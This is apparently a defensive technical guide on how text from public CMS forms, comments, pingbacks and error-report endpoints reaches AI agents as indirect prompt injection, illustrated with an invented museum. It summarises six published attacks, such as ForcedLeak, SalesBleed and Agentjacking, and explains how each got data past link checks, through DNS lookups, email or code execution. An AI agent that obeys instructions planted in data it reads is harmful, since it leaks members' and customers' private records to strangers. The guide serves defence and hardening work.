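# Input validation and endpoint hardening for CMS APIs that feed content to AI agents

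## How text from a public form reaches an AI agent

A content management system (CMS) is software that stores a site's pages, comments and form entries and serves them to visitors and other programs. WordPress is the most widely used. When a visitor fills in a contact form or leaves a comment, the CMS saves the text in its database, usually without requiring a login. Until recently, a person would then read it. Site owners can now connect the same database to an AI agent, a language model that can carry out tasks by calling tools, such as those that look up records or send email. A stranger's message then becomes part of the model's input, and the model may follow it as if the site's owner had written it. This is called indirect prompt injection, an attack in which text that an agent reads as data makes it do what the text's author wants.

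### The CMS, its API and the agent's tools

Other programs reach a CMS through its application programming interface (API), a set of web addresses, called endpoints, that accept requests in a fixed format and return data. The requests travel over HTTP, the protocol that connects browsers and web servers. A GET request retrieves a page or a record, while a POST request carries data in its body for the server to process. Pressing "Send" on a contact form normally produces a POST request. Any program can send the same request to the same address with any text in any field, so a drop-down list or a character counter restricts only the people who use the form. An endpoint is public if it accepts data from senders who have not logged in, or who hold only a key that anyone can find.

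A language model on its own only produces text. It becomes an agent when an application gives it a list of tools and checks its output for requests to use them. The application carries out each request, adds the result to the model's input and runs the model again, until the model produces a final answer instead of another request.

Each connection between a model and a data source used to need its own code. Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 as an open standard to replace these separate integrations. A program that offers tools or data runs an MCP server, and the AI application contains an MCP client that connects to it. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the client first requests the server's list of tools, which includes each tool's name, plain-language description and input schema. The model selects a tool, the client sends the call to the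 server, and the server returns a result, which the client passes to the model. The specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the model can call them without a person choosing each one. It also says there "SHOULD" always be a human who can refuse a call, which in internet standards means a strong recommendation, not a requirement.

WordPress has made it easier to connect a site to AI agents. Since version 6.9, a plug-in can register a function of the site as an "ability", with typed inputs and outputs and a permission check. An official adapter offers abilities to agents as MCP tools. According to WordPress Developer Blog's *From Abilities to AI Agents*, the adapter's default server exposes only abilities that a developer has marked as public for MCP. Version 7.0 added a central screen where administrators connect outside AI providers, and InfoQ (2026) reported that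 agents such as Claude Code and Codex can read from and write to sites directly through the adapter. Model Context Protocol (2026) reports nearly half a billion monthly downloads of the protocol's main software kits. Automated builds presumably account for a good part of that figure, so it is a better measure of how much software contains MCP than of how many agents are in use.

### An invented museum

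From here on, the running example is an invented museum. Its website has a contact form with five fields: name, email address, membership number, a topic from a list, and a message. A submission is one set of data that a sender posts to a public endpoint and the CMS stores as a record. The form receives 10,000 submissions a month. Reading them at two minutes each would take about 330 hours a month, or the time of about two full-time employees.

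The museum has therefore connected an agent with three tools. The first fetches form submissions. The second looks up a member's record, which contains their postal address, renewal date and donation history. The third saves a draft reply for staff to review and send. Most messages are about opening hours, lost umbrellas and renewals, and the agent handles them well enough that nobody wants to stop using it.

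### One submission, from request to action

A visitor with a question about renewal presses "Send", and the browser issues a request of roughly this form:

```
POST /api/contact HTTP/1.1
Host: museum.example
Content-Type: application/json

{"name": "R. Okafor",
 "email": "r.okafor@mail.example",
 "membership_no": "48213",
 "topic": "renewal",
 "message": "My card runs out in March. Can I renew at the family rate?"}
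```

The CMS validates the request before storing anything. It can require the membership number to contain only digits, the topic to be on the list and the email address to be in a valid format. The message is free text, so the CMS restricts only its length and the characters it can contain. The question about the family rate passes, and a paragraph addressed to the agent would pass too, because both are prose of acceptable length. Some sites add a filter at this point that checks for hostile text.

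The CMS then writes the submission to its database with an identifier and a timestamp. The database stores the message as a string of characters, and no program interprets it there. Unless the museum also records where the message came from and stores that with it, a sentence from an anonymous sender has the same data type as one a curator wrote and looks much the same.

Later the agent starts work. An employee asks for the unread messages, or a schedule sets off the run, and the model selects the tool that fetches submissions. Commercial form plug-ins already offer this. The documentation of Gravity Forms, a form builder for WordPress, gives the case of a user who asks an assistant for all unread submissions from the contact form, whereupon the assistant calls a tool that lists entries. In the museum the call could look like this, leaving out the client's metadata and its credentials:

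```
POST /api/mcp HTTP/1.1
Host: museum.example
Mcp-Name: get_submission
Mcp-Method: tools/call
MCP-Protocol-Version: 2026-07-28

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "get_submission",
            "arguments": {"id": 90417}}}
```

This is also an HTTP POST request, but unlike the visitor's anonymous request, it includes a login. The CMS returns whatever that login is allowed to see.

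The server returns the record, and the client places its text in the model's context, which is everything the model takes in before it produces its next output. The context already holds the museum's standing instructions, the tool descriptions and the employee's request. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) governs how the record reaches the application, but leaves the developer to decide how the application uses the model and manages the context it receives. According to *MCP06:2025*, an entry in a list of MCP risks from the web-security foundation OWASP, agents routinely merge the content they retrieve with their instruction templates before they run the model.

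For the renewal question, the model then requests the record of member 48213 and saves a draft with the family rate in it. If the message had contained instructions and the model had followed them, the sender could have used the same two tools to, for example, look up somebody else's record and save a draft with that person's address in it. Other installations offer more tools. Gravity Forms' *MCP Server Settings Reference* lists tools that search and retrieve entries, as well as tools that change an entry's values, delete entries and trigger email notifications. One of its tools inserts a raw entry and bypasses validation, so a site that enables it has a second way into the same table, and the checks on the public form do not cover it.

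### Who reads the message, and when

The agent's request may come minutes or months after the visitor's, and this delay makes some web security habits ineffective. A hostile message does nothing when it arrives. The server confirms that it has received the form, the access log records one more successful POST among the day's three hundred or so, and the sender can go offline for good. Later, an employee's ordinary request triggers the effect in a different program with a different log. An investigator who starts from the strange draft or the unexplained lookup has to work back to a record that may be weeks old.

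The delay also means that text submitted before the agent was connected can reach it. If the museum has kept its submissions for three years, it holds 360,000 of them on the day it connects the agent, all accepted under checks designed only for human readers. New validation rules apply only to new submissions, so the old ones remain a risk until somebody reviews them or blocks the agent's access to them.

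The WordPress Developer Blog points out that MCP clients act as logged-in users in WordPress, and Gravity Forms tells its customers that a client has the same access to the plug-in as the account it logs in with. Both recommend a separate account with narrow permissions. However, the sample configurations on the WordPress page log in as the administrator, and people copy sample configurations. If the museum's membership manager connects an assistant with her own account, a stranger with no access to member records can put text in front of a program that can open all of them.

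Fluent Forms, another form builder for WordPress, suggests that users ask their assistant to summarise the last ten entries of the contact form. The same page says that submissions "can contain text from anyone", which is why Fluent Forms treats them as untrusted. Its MCP server is off by default, and changing a form or an entry requires a preview and then a second, confirming request within five minutes. This is a sensible guard against silent changes, but reading requires no confirmation, so a malicious submission could still cause an agent that can pass on what it reads to leak data.

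### Why the defences against SQL injection do not carry over

Web developers have faced a similar problem before with SQL injection, an attack in which text from a form becomes part of a command in SQL, the language programs use to send commands to a database. The attack is possible when a program builds the command by joining the fixed part, a quotation mark, the visitor's text, and another quotation mark. If the visitor's text contains a quotation mark, the database treats that mark as the end of the value and the text after it as part of the command.

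Two defences work. Escaping puts a special character in front of the quotation mark, or doubles it, so that the database treats it as part of the value. A parameterised query is the sounder method. The program first sends the command with a placeholder where the value should go:

```
SELECT * FROM members WHERE membership_no = ?
```

The database works out the structure of this command before it receives the value separately, so nothing in the value can change that structure. This separation is based on grammar and holds for every possible input.

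In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Simon Willison (2025) recalls that he named prompt injection after SQL injection because both come from mixing trusted and untrusted content. He complains that many people now use the term for what he calls jailbreaking, where a user tries to talk a chatbot into saying what its maker forbids. Developers who confuse the two tend to dismiss prompt injection as the model vendor's problem, when it is a vulnerability in their own application. OWASP also compares prompt injection to SQL injection, with the model in place of the interpreter and the text as the payload.

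In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which warns against this comparison. In it, David C, the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, accepts that the two look alike but disputes developers' inference that a similar fix must exist. He gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the model to approve it, and the candidate's data becomes an instruction. A database can enforce the separation between commands and values because it processes them differently, but David C writes that in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'".

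A token is a word or a piece of a word, which the model handles as a number. The museum's instructions, the tool descriptions and the visitor's message all become tokens in one sequence, and the model uses the whole sequence to calculate which token is likely to come next. A program can escape the small set of characters that have a structural role in SQL, but English has no equivalent set. A request to send the member list uses the same letters, spaces and full stops as a question about the cloakroom, so escaping characters can't make the request harmless. Encoding is still necessary to stop a browser from running a script in a comment, but the model can still read the comment's words and act on them.

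The same gap appears in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification, which requires servers to sanitise tool outputs and recommends that clients validate results before passing them to the model. A program can easily validate structured results, for example by checking that a renewal date is a date. For the message field, a schema can check that the value is a string and that it is not too long, but it can't determine whether the string is also an instruction, because that depends on its meaning.

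Developers can put marks around the visitor's message to show that it is data, and model makers train their models to give the developer's instructions priority over anything inside such marks. David C considers these measures useful because they make an attack harder. But the marks are tokens too, and the priority is only a tendency learned in training, whereas a database separates commands from data by a rule that no input can break. He concludes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated in the way SQL injection can be. His argument is based on how current models work, so it may not hold for all future ones, but that matters little to someone who has to secure a site now.

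He also draws a comparison with the "confused deputy", a privileged program that someone without its privileges induces to act for them. An ordinary confused deputy is a bug that a programmer can fix, but he considers language models "inherently confusable". Designers should therefore assume that a model will sometimes obey the wrong person, and consider what it could then do. He says the damage could extend to the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. If an organisation cannot tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

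### Three conditions for data theft

Willison gives a test for data theft that requires no knowledge of models. An agent is vulnerable when it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. Removing any one of these prevents this kind of theft, even if the message has completely misled the model. However, an agent that cannot send anything out can still overwrite or delete records.

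The museum's agent meets the first two conditions, with its member records and its contact form. It may also meet the third, a way to send data out, even though it can only save email drafts. Replies go to the address the visitor typed into the form, so if a draft contains another member's details, a hurried employee could leak them by pressing "Send". The details might also leak before anyone sends the draft. Willison counts any HTTP request as a way out, including the one a browser makes to load an image. If the screen that shows the draft loads images from outside addresses, the browser can send out whatever the agent has written into an image's address as soon as somebody opens the draft. Willison's *ForcedLeak* describes how researchers demonstrated this kind of leak against Salesforce in 2025, using a public web form as the way in.

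The three conditions can also come from different products. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different makers, and Willison considers this the main reason the dangerous combination is so easy to assemble. A plug-in's maker can require confirmation before its own tools run but has no control over the others. If the museum's membership manager connects her mailbox to the assistant that already reads the contact form, the assistant gains a direct way to send data out without any change to the CMS.

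## Attacks shown through public forms and open endpoints

Between September 2025 and September 2026, security companies published six demonstrations in which a stranger posted text to a public endpoint and an AI agent later acted on it. Five used web forms, and one used the address where websites send error reports. Most of the products are customer databases, not content management systems, but the text followed the same path as it would at the museum. A server stored it, and an agent read it when an employee asked for something routine.

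### Three attacks through Salesforce's lead forms

Salesforce sells customer relationship management (CRM) software, which stores records of a company's customers, contacts and deals. Its Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put a form on its public website and saves each entry as a "lead", the record of a possible customer. Companies can also use Salesforce's Agentforce platform to build AI agents on the same database.

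The security company Noma reported an attack on this combination, which it named ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. According to The Hacker News (2025), the attacker put instructions in the form's Description field. ThaiCERT's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Risks CRM Data Exposure via Prompt Injection* (2025) gives the field's limit as 42,000 characters, or about 7,000 English words, far more than a sales enquiry needs. When an employee later asked the agent to process the lead, it did so but also followed the attacker's instructions. It searched the CRM for other leads and sent their details out in a request for an image on a server the attacker controlled.

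To guard against this, Salesforce had a Content Security Policy, which lists the addresses from which a browser may load a page's images, scripts and other content. The policy should have blocked an image from an unknown server. However, one of the listed domains had expired, and anyone could buy it for as little as $5. The policy worked as written, so it still allowed content from that domain after the organisation Salesforce trusted no longer owned it.

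Noma scored the flaw 9.4 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale for vulnerabilities, up from an initial 9.1, according to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*. Nudge Security's *ForcedLeak indirect prompt injection in Salesforce Agentforce* (2025) dates Salesforce's acknowledgement of the report to 31 July. Salesforce had patches in place by 8 September, according to Apostol's *ForcedLeak Vulnerability in Salesforce Agentforce Exposed CRM Data* (2025). Noma published its findings on 25 September.

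In April 2026 another company, Capsule Security, published PipeLeak, an attack that also started from a public lead form. Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) reports that the form accepted arbitrary text from people who had not logged in, and that the agent treated instructions in it as trusted prompts. The agent sent the lead data out with its own email tool, which the main fix for ForcedLeak, a list of approved web addresses, did not restrict.

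Zenity Labs followed on 24 September 2026 with SalesBleed, which used Web-to-Lead again. According to Poireault (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk*, the agent had a tool called Query Records, which in a typical installation can reach accounts, contacts and more. Zenity's demonstration took company names and deal sizes, but Zenity says an attacker could have used the same instructions to request anything the tool could reach. Antipov (2026) writes in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM* that the attack can reach only data that the employee making the request has the right to access.

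The attack sent the data out inside an image address, as in ForcedLeak. By then Salesforce was checking links and images in the agent's output against its Trusted URLs list, but the check mishandled some domain endings and character sequences. Poireault describes the data transfer as based on DNS, the system that translates a server's name into a numerical address. A computer has to look up the name before it can contact the server, and the lookup ends at a name server run by whoever owns the domain. If the agent has written customer data into the name, the lookup can deliver the data to that name server even if the computer never connects to the web server.

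Antipov reports that the request carrying the data could already have gone out by the time Agentforce told the employee that security policy had blocked the content. The employee would have had every reason to think that the defence had worked.

SalesBleed also had two variants in Slack, the workplace messaging service. In one, a link containing CRM data leaked the data as soon as the message appeared, without a click, because Slack automatically fetches linked pages to show previews. In the other, the agent replied in a work conversation without asking for confirmation or making clear who had caused the message. An outsider could use this to send phishing messages to employees from inside their own company. The malicious lead also stayed in the database, so each new request about it could trigger the instructions again.

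### Forms connected to agents that customers build

Capsule's other finding, ShareLeak, affected Microsoft's Copilot Studio, which companies use to build their own agents. The attacker's text entered through a form in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for storing and publishing an organisation's documents, lists and internal pages. SharePoint is the closest to a CMS of the products in the six cases. Security Boulevard reports that the form input could trigger actions connected to the agent and send customer data to an attacker's email address.

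Microsoft treated this as a vulnerability in its product and assigned it the identifier CVE-2026-21520, which Tenable's *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) dates to 22 January 2026. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026) lists a CVSS score of 7.5, with no login or user action required. The score is based on a serious loss of confidentiality but no loss of integrity, even though the attack made an agent send an email that its owner had not asked for. A CVSS score can therefore leave out part of what a hijacked agent does.

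Claw Times, a news site, dates Capsule's report to 24 November 2025 and the patch to 15 January 2026. It also claims that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, but this is best treated as unconfirmed. Claw Times is a second-hand source and calls the patch four months old when three months had passed. Neither Capsule nor Microsoft has confirmed a leak after the patch. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in a monitor of AI incidents, mentions continuing risks "despite patches", but its summary is AI-generated and describes no such leak. Microsoft's own entry, as STAR Labs reproduces it, lists an official fix, but it dates from January and could not have recorded a failure found later. A company with a SharePoint form connected to an agent can check its own installation with a harmless test submission.

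OpenAI's Agent Builder lets customers with little or no programming knowledge assemble an agent from ready-made blocks. In October 2025, the week after its release, the security company PromptArmor used it to build a sales assistant that read form entries, looked up CRM data and sent personalised emails. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration in OpenAI Agent Builder via MCP* describes how an entry in a Google Form made the assistant email Salesforce data to an attacker. The workflow included a "guardrail" block, which uses a language model to check text for problems, but it did not stop the attack.

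PromptArmor chose and connected the tools itself, so the test shows that a plausible workflow is vulnerable, not that any particular company had built one. Still, the combination is not unusual, because a sales assistant needs to read enquiries, look up customers and send email to be useful.

According to PromptArmor, OpenAI says it knows about the problem and recommends protections for users to put in place. PromptArmor objects that this leaves the burden with people who may not understand the threat, and the objection is hard to dismiss for a product aimed at non-programmers. OpenAI can reasonably answer that only the customer knows which data an agent needs and whom it should be able to email. But customers can only make that choice well if someone has explained that attackers can reach the agent through a contact form.

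AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World* recounts how Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, planted instructions in a support ticket handled by ServiceNow's software. The agent that read the ticket had been set up for simple work such as sorting requests, but it passed the job to other agents, including one that could read customer records and one that could send email. ServiceNow told Costello that the system was operating "as designed". It then updated its documentation and warned customers by email, but agents can still pass work to one another by default.

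This case is not one of the six because support tickets are not always open to the public, but it bears on two decisions the museum might make. Shortening the message field would not be enough protection, since Costello needed only one line of text, far less than Salesforce's 42,000 characters. The agent that reads the form could also do more damage than its own list of tools suggests if it can ask other agents for help.

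### Error reports as a way in

The remaining case involved an endpoint for error reports rather than a form. Sentry collects error reports from websites and apps. When a script fails in a visitor's browser, code on the page sends Sentry a report so that the site's developers can find the fault. The report includes a key called a DSN (Data Source Name), which identifies the project. The browser needs the key to send the report, so the key is in the page's source code, where anyone can read it. The key lets its holder submit reports but not read them.

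In June 2026, Tenet Security showed that a write-only key for reporting errors can become dangerous when developers give their error list to a coding agent. Without the agent, the worst outcome would probably be a false report in the list. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, the attacker posts an invented error to Sentry, with text formatted to look like part of Sentry's own template. This text goes in the message field and in the names of the context entries, which normally describe the circumstances of the fault. When a developer asks a coding agent to fix the unresolved problems, the agent fetches them through Sentry's MCP server, mistakes the attacker's text for guidance from Sentry and runs the recommended code.

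That code runs with all of the developer's privileges. In the other cases, the attacker had to get data out through one of the agent's tools, such as by loading an image or sending an email. Here the agent could run programs on the developer's machine, and a program can open its own connection to send data out. Such a program could also change the site's code if the developer has permission to do so.

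An inventory of a CMS's endpoints needs to include those run by other companies. The museum's web developer may have added an error-reporting script to every page years ago. The contact form is easy to find because visitors see it, but the error endpoint is invisible to them, belongs to another company and receives reports without involving the museum's server. If the developer now uses a coding agent to work through the error list, a stranger can reach that agent without sending anything to the CMS, so validation rules on the contact form would not help.

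Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* reports 2,388 exposed organisations and more than 100 agents that acted on injected errors in controlled testing. It also claims an 85% success rate. Tech Jacks Solutions checked the disclosure and classes the 85% and the 2,388 as self-reported, having found no second source for either.

The 2,388 figure is better read as a count of organisations that could receive a false report than of those whose agents would act on it. An outsider can see a Sentry key in a page's source, but can't tell from the key whether anyone at the organisation has connected an agent to the error list. The 85% rate depends on which agents Tenet tested, which commands they could run without asking, and how the developer phrased the request, so it can't be applied to another company's setup.

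Tenet also says it confirmed execution by agents at organisations ranging from a Fortune 500 company to independent developers. If so, some of the agents were running in their owners' normal working environments, with settings Tenet had not chosen. Tenet's claim of confirmed execution is stronger than the percentage, and would make Agentjacking the closest of the six to a field test.

Sentry reportedly acknowledged the problem but declined to fix its root cause, saying the platform had no technically defensible way to do so. This reasoning has some merit, because errors happen in the browsers of people who have no Sentry account, and a service that accepted reports only from known senders would miss most of the errors it is meant to collect. Sentry could still mark the visitor-supplied parts of a report more clearly when its MCP server returns them, although a model could still follow instructions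 in the marked text. Tech Jacks Solutions found no platform-level patch from Sentry or the major makers of coding agents, which leaves the defence to each development team.

### The six cases compared

| Case and finder | Endpoint and field | What the agent could reach | Way out | Dates | Fix and vendor's position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ForcedLeak (Noma) | Salesforce Web-to-Lead form, Description field | CRM lead records | Image request to an expired domain still on the approved list | Reported 28 July 2025; patched by 8 September; published 25 September | Salesforce recovered the domain and enforced a list of trusted addresses for agent output |
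| Agent Builder (PromptArmor) | Google Form entry | Salesforce CRM data and email | Email to the attacker | Published October 2025 | OpenAI recommends protections that users should implement |
| ShareLeak (Capsule) | SharePoint form input | Customer data, through actions connected to the agent | Email to the attacker | Reported 24 November 2025; patched 15 January 2026; published April 2026 | Microsoft issued a CVE and a patch; a claim that data still left is unconfirmed |
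| PipeLeak (Capsule) | Public lead form feeding Agentforce | CRM lead data | Email | Published April 2026 | Salesforce fixed the reported scenario and made confirmation the default for email actions |
| Agentjacking (Tenet) | Sentry's error-report endpoint, message field and context names | Whatever the developer's account can reach | Code running on the developer's machine | Published June 2026 | No platform-level patch; Sentry reportedly declined to fix the root cause |
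| SalesBleed (Zenity) | Salesforce Web-to-Lead form | CRM records open to the employee making the request; Slack | Image address, DNS lookup, Slack link preview | Reported 1 June 2026; link check fixed in August; full chain confirmed fixed by 21 September; published 24 September | Salesforce repaired the link check and made confirmation the default for risky Slack actions |

The two accounts of SalesBleed differ slightly on dates. Poireault says Salesforce fully fixed the link check on 18 August, which resolved the issues. Antipov says Zenity confirmed this fix on 19 August, checked the labelling of Slack messages the next day and had confirmed the repair of the whole chain by 21 September. Both can be right if Poireault means only the theft of CRM data and Antipov includes the Slack phishing.

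### What Salesforce changed, and what it left open

Salesforce's main fixes for ForcedLeak and SalesBleed dealt with outgoing links. After ForcedLeak, it regained control of the expired domain and began enforcing the Trusted URLs list on its agents' output. The company's alert, quoted by The Hacker News, describes the list as protection against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". Salesforce thus expected some injections to succeed and tried to limit what they could do. The lead form stayed open to anyone, and the agent kept reading the submissions.

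This choice was defensible, because a company installs a lead form so that strangers can write to it, and requiring them to log in first would defeat the purpose. Checking a link is also much easier than checking a paragraph, because a program can compare the link's domain with a list and get a definite answer.

But a definite answer can still be wrong. In ForcedLeak, the list was out of date. In SalesBleed, the list may have been correct, but the program that checked addresses against it misread some. PipeLeak sent data out by email, which a link check does not cover. Salesforce began enforcing the list in September 2025, and Zenity reported a way past it on 1 June 2026.

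Salesforce's replies have been worded narrowly, which fits this history. Before ForcedLeak, Zenity had reported another vulnerability, and Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had "fixed the specific issue" on 11 July 2025. Noma reported ForcedLeak seventeen days later. In April 2026, Claw Times quoted Salesforce as saying that it had "remediated the specific scenario described" in PipeLeak. Both statements may be accurate, and a vendor can hardly promise more when nobody knows how to eliminate this class of attack. Customers should not take either statement to mean that similar attacks are blocked.

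In September 2025, Itay Ravia of Aim Labs told The Hacker News that ForcedLeak was a variant of EchoLeak, a similar flaw his research group had found earlier at Microsoft, and that more would follow in popular agents. Ravia has a commercial interest in such predictions, but a year later this one looks sound.

Requiring confirmation is a different kind of control because it can cover an action regardless of the text that led to it. Salesforce now requires it by default for email actions and for risky actions in Slack. Its value depends on whether the user is asked before data is sent. Antipov compares SalesBleed with a flaw found in the coding tool Kiro in September 2026 that could let working data reach an attacker's server before the user gave permission. To check whether a block or a confirmation works, a site owner therefore has to look at the network traffic as well as the screen.

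The Hacker News also relays advice for Salesforce customers to check existing leads for unusual instructions, validate input strictly and sanitise data from untrusted sources. Checking existing leads matters even after a patch to outgoing links, because an old malicious lead may be able to send data out through a route that somebody finds later.

### How strong the evidence is

All six demonstrations come from companies that sell security for AI agents or related services, so they have a reason to look for alarming results and give them memorable names. But the affected vendors' responses support several of the findings. Microsoft issued a CVE for ShareLeak, with confidence in the report marked as "confirmed" in the entry. Salesforce changed its product after each of the three reports about lead forms. These responses leave little doubt that text from a public form could make the Microsoft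 and Salesforce agents leak data.

The evidence for the other two cases is weaker. PromptArmor attacked a workflow it built itself, and the main figures for Agentjacking come only from Tenet. Both attacks are still plausible because they use features that the products openly offer. In PromptArmor's case, a form entry reaches an agent that can send email, and in Agentjacking, an error report reaches an agent that can run code.

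How often such an attack would succeed is much less certain. A researcher can demonstrate a vulnerability with a single success, perhaps after many failed attempts, so the museum cannot tell from these cases whether one hostile submission in two would work or one in a thousand. Even a low success rate would offer limited reassurance, since a public form also lets an attacker try many times.

No criminal is publicly confirmed to have used a form in this way. Microsoft lists ShareLeak as "not exploited". EPSS, a system that estimates the chance that somebody will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days, gives it about 0.1% on Tenable's page and 1.4% on STAR Labs' page. Both estimates are low, though they change over time. However, they cover only a flaw that Microsoft had already patched. The many agents that companies have connected to forms themselves have no CVE and therefore no estimate.

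Evidence from outside the laboratory comes mainly from surveys of the live web. In April 2026, Google and the security company Forcepoint each published findings on prompt injections there, and Google reported a 32% rise in malicious cases. These findings suggest that people other than researchers have started to try the technique, but they don't show how common it is, since the 32% rise could be from a very small number.

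A survey of web pages does not measure attacks on forms. Anyone who scans the web can find hostile instructions left on pages for visiting agents, but a message sent through a contact form goes into a private database, where no outside survey can count it. Published comments are the exception, because they appear on the page as well as in the CMS. The absence of confirmed criminal cases is therefore real but limited evidence, since a company might not notice such a theft or might not announce it.

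There also appears to be no documented case of this attack through WordPress, Drupal (another widely used CMS) or one of their form plug-ins. These systems may still be vulnerable, because the form plug-ins described in the previous section already let agents read entries from strangers, as the setup that failed at Salesforce did. The lack of documented cases may be because the tools are new and researchers have so far concentrated on products with large corporate customers, where a finding attracts more attention.

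If such a case appears, the repair may be harder to organise. Salesforce runs the form, the database and the agent platform, so it could change the link check for all its customers at once. The museum's CMS, form plug-in, assistant and email service may come from four different makers. Each maker can fix its own product, but only the museum knows that the four are connected.

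## Finding the open endpoints and restricting who can post

Hardening starts with an inventory of these connections. For every route an outsider can use to submit text, the inventory lists the record that stores the text and each agent that can read that record. Most site owners could list their forms from memory, but they are less likely to know which agents read which records, because an employee can connect an assistant with their own login without telling anyone.

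### The museum's inventory

Some routes have no visible form. A webhook is a message that another company's server posts to the site when something happens, such as a ticket sale. GraphQL is a query language for APIs, and a GraphQL mutation is a request that changes stored data. All mutations usually go to the same address, so one entry in a list of addresses can cover dozens of ways to change data. An ingest key is a write-only key like the one in the Agentjacking case.

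Suppose the museum now has three agents: the enquiry agent that answers messages from the contact form, the membership manager's assistant with access to her CMS account and mailbox, and the web developer's coding agent.

| Route | Who can write | Record it fills | Agents that can read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contact form | Anyone | Form submission, with a copy in the enquiries mailbox | Enquiry agent, membership assistant |
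| Comments on exhibition pages | Anyone | Comment, including those awaiting approval | Membership assistant |
| Link notifications from other sites | Anyone with a web page | Comment | Membership assistant |
| Account registration and profile | Anyone with an email address | Member record: display name, access needs | Enquiry agent, membership assistant |
| Shop reviews | Anyone with an account | Review | Membership assistant |
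| School-visit form with file upload | Anyone | Form submission, and a file in the media library | Enquiry agent (submission only), membership assistant |
| Ticket seller's webhook | The ticket seller, passing on what buyers type | Order, with the buyer's note | Membership assistant |
| GraphQL mutation for event sign-up | Anyone | Event registration, with a "questions" field | Membership assistant |
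| Error-report key | Anyone who reads the page source | Error report at Sentry | Coding agent |

The membership assistant appears in eight of the nine rows because it can read whatever the manager can. She connected it to help with renewals, and it hardly needs to read shop reviews for that. The enquiry agent's exposure is less obvious because the member record looks like the museum's own data. Members type their own display names and access needs, so part of each record is outside text.

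Submitted text can also end up in more than one place. The form plug-in for the Payload CMS can email staff a notification containing every field of a submission, according to Payload's *Form Builder Plugin*. If the museum blocked the assistant from the submissions table, a hostile message could still reach it through the emailed notification. Uploaded files also contain text in their names and metadata as well as their contents, and an agent that only lists the media library will still read the names.

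No single tool finds every route. Strapi, the company behind the open-source CMS of the same name, recommends the command `strapi routes:list`, which prints each registered route with its method, path and handler. The web server's access log shows which routes have received requests, and any route that accepted a POST, PUT or PATCH request without a login belongs in the inventory. Neither the command nor the log covers data that visitors' browsers send to other companies. The developer can find those requests by loading each type of page and watching the browser's network panel. They can then send a harmless, distinctive phrase through every route and search the databases and mailboxes for it.

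A test on a copy of the site may miss an open route. A 2026 WordPress change, *Disable pings/trackbacks for local, development, and staging environments*, turns off link notifications everywhere except on the live site. A developer who checks only the staging copy would conclude that this route is closed, even if it is open on the live site.

To fill in the last column, the museum needs a list of every token, password and account that an agent uses. Strapi makes this fairly easy. According to Strapi's *MCP server*, the server is off by default, and each agent connects with an Admin token whose permissions determine the content types and fields it can read. WordPress needs more frequent checks because, as NexterWP's *MCP Security for WordPress* points out, any plug-in can register abilities. The museum should recheck the inventory whenever it installs a plug-in or connects an assistant.

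### What WordPress accepts by default

WordPress has no contact form of its own, so the rules for forms depend on the plug-in. Comments are built in, and the installation code in *populate_options* opens them on new posts without requiring a login. Commenters must give a name and an email address, but WordPress doesn't check that the address belongs to them. By default, WordPress holds a comment for approval if the author has no previously approved comment or if the text contains two or more links.

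Approval offers little protection to an agent. It controls whether the public sees a comment, but WordPress stores pending and approved comments in the same table. An agent whose account can moderate comments can read the pending ones, and summarising them is the sort of job people give an assistant. Approval is also easy to get. A stranger can post a compliment about the café, wait for an employee to approve it, and then post again under the same name and email address without the new comment being held.

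Programs can also submit comments through the REST API, WordPress's current interface for other software, and through its predecessor, XML-RPC. Both refuse anonymous comments by default, according to WordPress's documentation of two filters (hooks in the code), *rest_allow_anonymous_comments* and *xmlrpc_allow_anonymous_comments*. *Changeset 39327* (rmccue, 2016) turned anonymous comments off in the REST API because of spam, but left a filter so that plug-ins and themes could turn them on again. The settings screen doesn't show whether a plug-in or theme has done this, so the site's developer should search the code for both filter names.

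Link notifications are easier to overlook. When another site links to a WordPress post, it can send a pingback, and WordPress then fetches the linking page and stores its title and some of the text around the link as a comment. The *wp_xmlrpc_server::pingback_ping* method in WordPress takes two web addresses and no credentials. A trackback is an older kind of notification in which the other site posts the title and excerpt itself. New WordPress sites accept both. A stranger can therefore add text to the comments table without using the comment form, bypassing any CAPTCHA or length limit on that form.

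WordPress's `xmlrpc_enabled` filter doesn't close this route. WPPaste's *xmlrpc_enabled WordPress Filter Hook* explains that it disables only the methods that require a login, so pingbacks, which don't require one, continue. To block them, a developer can use the `xmlrpc_methods` filter to remove `pingback.ping` and the `pre_trackback_post` hook to reject trackbacks. According to WordPress, the 2026 change also added a filter that turns off both on a live site with one line of code. Changing the default in the settings affects only new posts.

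XML-RPC is on by default. In September 2025, a user asked WordPress to turn it off by default on new installs because bots use it to guess passwords (aqueos, 2025, *disable xml-rpc by default on new install*). WordPress' *Options* lists XML-RPC as off by default, but it describes a setting that the current installation code deletes as unused. Sending a request from outside is a more reliable way to check whether XML-RPC is on than reading the documentation or the settings screen.

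Account registration is off by default. If the museum turns it on, new users get the subscriber role, which has the fewest permissions, but they can still choose a display name and write a biography.

### Drupal, Strapi and Payload

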